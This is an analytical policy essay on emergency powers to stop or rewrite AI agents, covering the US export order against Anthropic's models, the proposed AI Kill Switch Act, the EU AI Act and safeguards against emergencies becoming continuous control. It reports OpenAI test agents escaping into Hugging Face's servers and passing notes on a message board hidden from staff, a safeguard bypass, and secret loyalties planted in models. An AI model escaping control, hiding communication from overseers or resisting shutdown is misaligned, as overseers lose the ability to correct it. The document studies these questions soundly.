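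The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. A government could use such a scale to decide in advance how serious a bypass must be to trigger an override, but the draft is voluntary and the companies writing it have an interest in a high threshold.

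#### The staged return

On June 26, Commerce again allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

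Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Weakness in the old safeguards had prompted the order, but the company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

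Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic lists four:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before release.
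- It will quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presents these as partly existing work and partly its own new proposals. The published accounts do not show which ones the government insisted on, so another company in the same position would not know what it had to do to get its models back.

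#### Arguments over the order's legality

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible. US export rules cover technology as well as physical goods. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The letter to Anthropic also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

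However, the regulation cited in the letter covers military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use the models served. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to restrict chip exports to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

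The main legal dispute is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. When a foreign user sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets a reply, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department stated in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

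The government could reply that a model's answer could qualify as technology if it helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks, because the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. It could also reply that access alone might let foreign laboratories copy part of what a model can do, because they can train their own models on a large number of its answers, a technique called distillation.

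The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers. It compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled code. That is also possible with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled code.

A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could fix the problem.

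#### The court case

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It employed Canadian developers in Canada and said that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, and that the models were informational materials, which an economic sanctions statute protects from control.

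Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. A future challenger would have to show that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the statute that courts normally use to review federal agencies.

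Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore act alone to suspend a model used around the world, without publishing its evidence, and lift the suspension when it was satisfied.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a power designed for stopping AI systems. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917.

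#### Which systems it covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company responsible must also offer the system to others, for example through an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would not cover the hospital group, since the group uses its agent only for its own purchasing, but it might cover the developer of the agent's model.

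Read literally, the revenue test leaves out new models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so it would have met the test in June 2026 only if the Secretary counted Anthropic's revenue from earlier models. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. The department could also use later updates to extend its power to smaller companies.

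#### What triggers an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
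- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only one kind of incident in the bill, the one involving deaths or economic damage, requires any harm, although the sponsors present the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) as a response to AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. On a literal reading, the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users might count as a loss of control, because the model was pursuing users' approval instead of what OpenAI intended. The Secretary's response would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

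The bill probably would not have authorized the suspension of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got around a safeguard, but the model did not resist a shutdown, hide anything from its monitors or pursue a goal of its own. Even if Congress passed the bill, the government could use export law in a similar case and avoid its limits.

#### What the government could order

Companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps when there is credible evidence of a risk, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider whether each measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

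In an emergency, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order the company to act. The company would carry out the order itself. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the incident and the actions it had ordered.

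These duties would help incident investigators more than the people who depend on the system. The bill does not require a safe state, and its notification rule would allow a company to warn the hospitals after their agent had stopped.

#### Appeals, penalties and restarting

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill gives customers no such right, so a hospital group that lost its agent would have to persuade its developer to appeal or find another legal ground.

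Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that corrected a trivial violation or a technical defect within 30 days would not be in breach.

The bill does not specify when a system may run again. An order would need no end date, and the Secretary would have no duty to review it once the danger had passed. A company that fixed the fault after its 48 hours had expired could only ask the department to lift the order or go to court.

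#### The Hugging Face incident

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. But the definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a structured test. They also used a model OpenAI had not yet released, while the bill applies to systems a company makes available to others.

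The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and this argument would not solve the problem that the model was unreleased. The incident therefore probably fell outside the bill. The published text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may explain the poor fit.

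Broader wording would not have stopped the attack either, because OpenAI did not discover its agents' involvement until the attack was over.

#### Its status

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will hold the fourth-highest position among House Democrats.

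### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its detailed stopping requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain sensitive uses and in some regulated products. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can halt them in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act does not define a safe state. Perez observes that the requirement also leaves open how to handle a system that evades the stop and who is accountable if nobody presses the button in time.

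Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the national authority. "Reason to think" is a low threshold, which suits a system that staff can easily do without but suits an agent that dispatches ambulances much less well, because the article makes no exception for cases where a sudden suspension would be more dangerous than the fault. It also does not specify when the deployer may resume use.

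National authorities can order a company to correct a dangerous high-risk system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterward.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in the summer of 2026, though many descriptions of the Act still give the original start date of August 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. The list includes emergency dispatch but not buying medicines for a hospital, so the hospital group's agent would probably never fall under Articles 14 and 26.

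The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the hospital agent. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. A provider that refuses could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

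A careful evaluation reduces the risk of a wrongful stop, but it takes time. The Commission could therefore use these powers more easily against a model with a persistent flaw than against agents already breaking into a company's servers.

### Korea, Vietnam and California

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, separately lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct certain violations. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large company might find cheaper than suspending a profitable service.

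Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to urgently repair, suspend or withdraw a system and notify the authorities after a serious incident. The authorities can also demand suspension, withdrawal or a new assessment. Unlike the American bill, the law gives the company the first duty to stop the system, even without an order from an official.

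California came close to adopting a shutdown requirement in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it focused on a model's cost and size without considering whether the model was used in a risky setting. The state's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

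SB 1047's shutdown requirement excluded copies of a model outside the developer's control, and the AI Kill Switch Act also depends on a company that can carry out the order. Neither would help much if the hospital agent ran on openly released weights.

### Orders that change an agent

Several of the laws in force described here might allow a government to demand changes to a running agent, but none expressly authorizes it to choose the agent's new goals. An EU authority can require a company to correct a system, and the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk. Retraining a model could satisfy either demand. The company would then choose the new instructions or training to fix the problem the authority specified.

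The AI Kill Switch Act is less clear about whether the Secretary could order a change to a system prompt. An emergency order may require "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which "may include" stopping the system or cutting off its users. "Include" suggests that other actions are possible, so the Secretary might claim this power. The company could answer that everything else in the bill concerns shutting systems down or limiting them. Congress could settle this by making the list of permitted actions exhaustive.

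The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, goes further. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order dangerous systems "modified" as well as disconnected or disabled, which could include changing their goals, depending on the exact terms. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules in place, and that nobody could modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause. A developer might then be unable to retrain a faulty model. The House and Senate versions are both in committee.

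#### Filters and lost capabilities

An order to add a filter or remove a capability can be a stop or a rewrite, depending on how the company carries it out. Anthropic's new classifier is a partial stop, because it blocks certain requests without altering Fable 5's weights or instructions. Disabling the hospital agent's ordering tool would also be a partial stop.

Fine-tuning an agent to remove a capability counts as a rewrite if side effects change what the agent pursues, even when the order covers only a dangerous skill. Adding a rule to the system prompt is also a rewrite, though it may be a small one. A regulator who wants only to stop an agent should therefore specify the method as well as the result.

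Switching an operation to an earlier version of a model, as described in the AI Kill Switch Act, is harder to classify. It stops the faulty version, but the agent keeps running on a model that may have learned different goals. The switch is less risky than an improvised rewrite if the company has already tested the older version with that agent.

| Law or bill | Can the government order a stop? | Can it order a filter or the loss of a capability? | Can it order new goals? |
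|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In effect, by requiring a license | Not directly, but it can make a license depend on one | No express power |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes | Probably | Unclear, because the list of actions is open-ended |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, by withdrawal or recall | Yes, as a correction | Not expressly, though a correction may involve a rewrite |
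| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, after an evaluation finds serious concern | Not expressly, though reducing a risk may involve a rewrite |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Possibly, under the power to order modifications |

A government that can only order a stop may still obtain other changes by refusing to lift it. Commerce's letter did not order Anthropic to build a new classifier, but the models became available again only after the company had built one and made its four commitments. An official with open-ended power to suspend the hospital agent could likewise keep it off until the group agreed to buy only from domestic suppliers. The group would edit the prompt itself, so the government would have changed the agent's goal without ordering the change.

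## How emergency overrides can become continuous control

The hospitals can lose control of their agent without anyone planning it if an outside party uses its emergency power so often, or keeps its emergency measures in place so long, that it ends up running the agent.

Under *continuous control*, an outside party routinely decides, or must approve, what an agent does. An arrangement comes closer to this the more of the agent's decisions the outside party makes, the more kinds of decision these include, and the longer the arrangement lasts.

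| Outside measure | Decisions affected | Range | Duration | Continuous control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer suspends the model after an alarm | All | All purchasing | One night | No |
| A regulator approves every order for one scarce antibiotic | Very few | One drug | No end date | Only over that drug |
| The developer screens every order and can block it | All | All purchasing | No end date | Yes |
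| A government has "buy only from domestic suppliers" added to the prompt | Nearly all | All purchasing | No end date | Yes |

The government in the last row intervenes only once, but its rewrite affects every later order until somebody reverses it. A measure of control should therefore count the decisions affected rather than the interventions. A stop with no end date also affects every later order, but the hospitals notice it at once and can buy their medicines another way.

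The hospital group would have to define in its contracts when a long emergency becomes continuous control, because no natural boundary separates the two. For example, the contracts could require the same approval as for any permanent change if an outside party determined more than one order in twenty for more than thirty days.

Emergency powers can grow into continuous control by at least five routes, and several can operate at once.

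### Triggers widen

People usually write emergency rules with a severe case in mind. The hospital group might first allow its AI developer to block any order that would endanger a patient. After a near miss, the developer asks to block orders that *could* endanger a patient. After a second, it asks to block orders that look unusual. Each request is reasonable, but a new supplier or a flu outbreak also produces unusual orders.

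Fear of blame encourages officials to use emergency overrides routinely. If an official fails to stop an agent that then harms patients, everyone can see the mistake, but if she stops a harmless agent, nobody can prove that the harm she feared would never have happened.

Public alarm adds to the pressure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

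The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has broad triggers from the start. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists a system that ignores instructions in a high-stakes setting among the bill's loss-of-control scenarios. Read literally, that might include an agent that overlooked one line of a hospital's system prompt, a common error. Adam Thierer, a critic of the bill at the R Street Institute, told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it. This is a prediction, since Congress has not passed the bill, but the wording would give officials wide discretion over when to use the power.

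### Detecting emergencies requires permanent monitoring

Emergencies come without warning, so somebody has to watch the agent all the time. This monitoring can grow quickly, as it did in OpenAI's response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the attack, the company concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's use of frontier models and its main training runs. According to the Spanish-language site Diario TI, OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behavior running in the evaluation where the attack began. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that its employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping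 track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It also monitored every use of its newer model, Astra, that involved tools. By late October, it had extended monitoring to all internal traffic of its programming agent, Codex, and to selected external deployments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. On November 18, OpenAI announced that it monitored frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings.

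The growth is hard to measure because these descriptions use different categories. Some of the external coverage may be older, since OpenAI's technical report on the attack mentions safeguards that the company already used in its public products. Still, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring within four months and has announced no date for reducing it.

Monitoring an agent turns into control when an unresolved alert leads to a stop by default. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Indian Express reports that the company also recommends alerts that pause a training run automatically. Under such rules, anyone who wants the work to continue has to disprove the alarm. That makes sense for a model in training that may be breaking out of its test environment. If a developer applied the same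 rules to customers' agents, the hospitals' purchasing would stop whenever an alarm was hard to interpret.

OpenAI has published no figures on how often it stops jobs, so the evidence so far supports the claim that observation is wide and lasting but gives little indication of whether intervention is frequent.

### Milder measures make intervention cheap

Under the decision rule for alarms, a stop is worthwhile when p × q × L exceeds its cost C. The lowest suspicion that justifies a stop is therefore

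p = C / (q × L)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a stop has a 0.9 probability of preventing $1 million of harm, so q × L is $900,000. If intervening costs $90,000, the outside party needs a suspicion of at least 10% to justify it. If it can get the same result for $900 by briefly holding one order, 0.1% is enough. Suppose also that the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and that suspicion reaches 10% for 5 of them and 0.1% for 2,000.

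| Cost of one intervention | Suspicion needed | Decisions that qualify each day | Share of all decisions | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 10% | 5 | 0.05% | $450,000 |
| $900 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 20% | $1.8 million |

The outside party now intervenes routinely rather than exceptionally, although it has applied the same rule throughout. The total cost has quadrupled, even though each intervention costs a hundredth of what it did before.

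If the suspicions are accurate, the extra interventions are worth their cost. But in that case, 2,000 decisions that each carry at least a 0.1% risk would cause two or more million-dollar accidents a day, and an agent that dangerous should not be buying medicines. If accidents are much rarer than that, most of the suspicions are exaggerated and most of the interventions are not justified under the rule. Few people can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk, and once an order is blocked, nobody finds out whether it would have caused an accident. The hospital group could have a pharmacist investigate a random sample of held orders and count how many were dangerous.

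The rule also treats each decision separately. C includes the delay to one order but not the effect of 2,000 delays a day on a pharmacy that has to plan around them.

This route is hard to close because mild measures are usually the right ones. The danger arises when an outside party also uses them where nobody would previously have intervened.

Easy interventions can also be hard to recognize. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Quinn that ran on Kimi K2.5, a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A researcher asked Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research into censorship by AI models. Its replies repeatedly broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to interference by the model's provider, which seems likely given the subjects, although the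 message does not confirm it. A hospital pharmacist who received such a message could not tell whether it came from an override or a technical fault.

### Restart conditions become standing rules

Whoever stops an agent can usually set conditions for restarting it, and those conditions may outlast the danger. After the heparin error, the hospital group might sensibly require a pharmacist to approve every heparin order while an engineer corrected the units. If nobody set an end date, pharmacists might still be approving those orders years later.

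The return of Claude Fable 5 followed this pattern in part. The government's order concerned two models and one way around a safeguard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter described by DW. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the company also agreed to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, a commitment that went beyond the two models in the order. Lutnick had already mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" in a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

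Anthropic also promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to give officials its threat reports before publishing them. These commitments give officials information and time to object before a release, but they do not let the government decide what a model does. The published commitments also do not cover what happens if officials object. On the three measures of continuous control, the arrangement is broad and has no end date, but the government so far determines few decisions.

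In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado objects that the two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what satisfied the government. So nobody outside the negotiations can tell when a condition has served its purpose.

A lasting condition can also be a sensible lesson from an accident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet and made this its general policy. Airlines keep many rules that investigators proposed after a crash. A condition deserves more suspicion if it has little to do with the fault that justified the stop, or if nobody is responsible for reviewing it.

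### The threat of an override shapes conduct

An outside party can influence an agent without using its power over the agent, as long as the people who run the agent expect the party to use that power. For example, a hospital group that feared another suspension might drop a foreign wholesaler simply because officials seemed to dislike the wholesaler.

Companies' behavior in the summer of 2026 is consistent with this. In its report on the return of Fable 5, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as trying to settle national security concerns in advance and avoid further delays. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in the same month as the order against Anthropic. Both companies had other reasons to cooperate, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the threat.

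A threat is more worrying when officials can choose its target freely. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. A company that sees a rival treated this way has a reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety.

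Maldonado expects customers to spread their work over several suppliers and hesitate to use American models in critical operations. She also warns that companies may disclose less about vulnerabilities if disclosure leads to recalls, which would make real emergencies harder to detect. The threat may also affect the agent, if Clark is right in *The Veto Variable* that a standing power to revoke a goal gives some agents a reason to weaken that power.

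### What political emergencies suggest

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. In a war or depression the state acquires new powers, and afterward it gives up only some of them, so it remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials and beneficiaries defend the new powers, courts accept them as precedents, and the public gets used to them. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks.

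Parts of this theory apply to AI. A company with a large monitoring system employs people to run it, and regulators may come to expect it. But companies have a motive to cut costs that governments often lack. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds computing work equal to about 20% of the work being monitored, and a competitor could save money by monitoring less. Higgs's ratchet is therefore more likely to apply to controls that cost their owner almost nothing, such as an extra line in a system prompt or an approval step that delays only customers.

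#### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to prevent permanent emergencies in the United States. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found four declared emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency for decades. In recent years more than forty emergencies have been in force at once. From 2001 to 2018, the export controls that the government later used against Fable 5 relied on a declared emergency because Congress had let the statute that normally authorized them lapse.

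Congress can vote to end an emergency, but since 1985 the president has been able to veto the resolution. President Trump did so twice in 2019, when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

Most of these emergencies have lasted a long time but stayed narrow, mainly freezing the assets of particular foreign people and organizations. They are good evidence that an expiry date does little when the holder of a power can renew it alone, but weaker evidence that emergency powers spread to new subjects.

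#### Rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger kind of expiry in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two months. The next extension would need 60%, the one after 70%, and every later one 80%. Under these rising thresholds, a fairly small minority could eventually end an emergency that had lost its justification.

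The six hospitals could adopt a similar rule for outside restrictions on their agent. Four hospitals would have to approve the first month of a restriction, five the second, and all six any month after that. This works only if the voters are independent. Ackerman was relying on a legislature with an opposition party, whereas managers who all report to the same chief executive would offer little protection, no matter how many had to agree.

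A rising threshold also makes sense only if the danger fades. An agent with an uncorrected fault is as dangerous in the sixth month as in the first, yet by then a single hospital could end the restriction. The vote should therefore decide only whether the *emergency* authority continues. The group could still keep the agent switched off, or adopt the restriction through its normal procedure and give its reasons.

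#### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. By this standard, an official who can suspend the hospital agent at will dominates the hospitals from the day she acquires the power. She would not dominate them if they could effectively contest her decisions and make her act in their interests.

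Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who hold a rival view of freedom, think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, someone's power to interfere takes away very little freedom if they will almost certainly never use it.

Pettit's argument applies to the people who depend on an agent. It would apply to the agent only if the agent had interests, which nobody has shown. The argument gives a good reason to limit a power before anybody abuses it, but it does not show how much protection against dangerous agents people should give up for that limit.

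### Why escalation is not inevitable

Governments do give up emergency powers. President Obama ended the emergencies over Liberia in 2015 and Ivory Coast in 2016. In 2023 Congress voted to end the Covid-19 emergency, and President Biden signed the resolution. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have criticized ratchet theories for not explaining why powers that expand in a crisis wouldn't shrink afterward.

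Some of the AI measures from 2026 were also withdrawn. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 after 18 days, and OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause. Both stops were expensive, so people had strong reasons to end them. A mild restriction that takes up a few minutes of each customer's day creates much less pressure to remove it.

Better monitoring can also give an agent more freedom. A hospital group that can review each order within minutes might let the agent place larger ones without prior approval. An increase in monitoring therefore doesn't by itself mean that the agent has become less independent.

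Continuous control may be right for a new or dangerous agent. Shapira and colleagues judged that their test agents could carry out defined tasks but could not reliably recognize when to hand a problem to their owner. Such agents should work under people who can step in without being asked. In one case, a researcher complained, with good reason, that an agent named Ash had published his name without permission, then rejected every remedy it offered and demanded a bigger one. Ash deleted researchers' details from its memory and finally agreed to leave the server where it worked. Its owner ended this by telling it to stay.

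The hospital group can justify such supervision openly, as it would for a trainee pharmacist, and say what the agent must do to earn more independence. After about 3,000 checked orders without a serious error, the group could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below 0.1%, provided that later orders resembled those it had checked. Supervision that begins as an emergency measure may never have such a test, because nobody had to argue for making it permanent.

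### The power to rewrite many agents

The danger is greatest when a few people can rewrite a large number of agents. When a developer changes the weights of a popular model, it changes every agent that runs on that model. If those agents do important work in hospitals, banks, ministries and armies, whoever controls the update has power over all of these institutions.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which someone uses AI to seize a government. Today that requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems replaced these people, a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper identifies three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law or their institution. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that users and inspectors would not detect. A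 small group could also keep the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, to itself.

An official with emergency power to rewrite agents could cite a real crisis to order new goals for agents across a government, then leave those goals in place after the crisis ends. If nobody had time to inspect an urgent repair, an insider at the developer could use it to give agents a hidden loyalty, which later tests might also miss.

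Someone with the power to stop many agents could also do great harm, for example by paralyzing hospitals or ministries. But everyone would notice, and they could not use the stopped agents to collect taxes or guard a building.

One reply to Davidson and colleagues is that today's agents do not have this kind of authority. People still command armies, and most agents write software or do office work. The objection is sound for now, but it would weaken as institutions gave agents more responsibility. Power over those agents would also be hard to take back once somebody held it.

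Competition offers another defense. If a government's agents run on models from several developers, no single developer can rewrite them all. But a government that can give orders to every developer could get around this, and so could an intruder who changed the system prompts instead of the weights.

The agents might refuse to help. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not assist an illegitimate seizure of power, even by Anthropic. But retraining could change that disposition, and Claude is also generally meant not to resist retraining. A person who controls retraining could therefore remove the refusal before using the agents to seize power.

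Developers need the power to rewrite models so they can correct faulty ones, so society also cannot solve the problem by abolishing that power. Davidson and colleagues instead recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the most powerful capabilities. Both measures would make it harder for a small group to act alone, but auditors cannot yet rule out a well-hidden loyalty.

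### Safeguards

The hospital group can build some safeguards into its own program. It needs contract terms to limit its developer's power, and it depends on the law to limit a government's power.

#### Automatic expiry

Every override should have an end date, and someone other than the person who ordered it should decide whether to renew it. The record of the National Emergencies Act suggests that independent renewal matters more than the end date. Letting a goal rewrite expire is harder than letting a stop expire, because the old goal may no longer suit the orders and notes that have accumulated since. The program should therefore pause the agent when a rewrite expires and let staff check the agent's open orders before they restore the old instructions.

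#### Published changes and tamper-evident records

Customers can object to an override only if they know about it. The developer or government should tell them what it changed, why, and when the change will end. It could also publish the share of decisions affected, the range of those decisions and how long the override has lasted, since these figures define continuous control. Some details may have to stay secret until engineers have fixed a weakness, but they should be published afterward. xAI published Grok's prompts but left out a line that had caused trouble, so someone independent should check that the published version is complete.

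A tamper-evident log makes later changes to the record detectable. Each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the contents of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controlled the only copy could recalculate the whole chain, so each of the six hospitals should hold its own copy. The log can't show an override that nobody recorded, so the program should refuse any override that arrives without a log entry.

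#### Outside review

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors show some of what such review can cover. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training. Apollo Research will receive records of flagged behavior and of interventions.

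The assessors are assigned to check whether the models are safe and the monitors work. Reviewers of the company's power to intervene would need to ask different questions, such as how often the company stopped a harmless job and how many restrictions stayed in place after they were no longer needed. Apollo's access to intervention records suggests that a company can share the necessary evidence with outsiders.

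People who lose an agent also need a way to contest the decision. For government orders, Maldonado proposes written notice, a chance to fix the problem, set timelines and an appeal. She would let regulators escalate only if the repair failed or there was a credible risk of catastrophe. A quick appeal matters most to customers. The order against Fable 5, for example, ended before any court could rule on it.

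#### Separate authority for stops and rewrites

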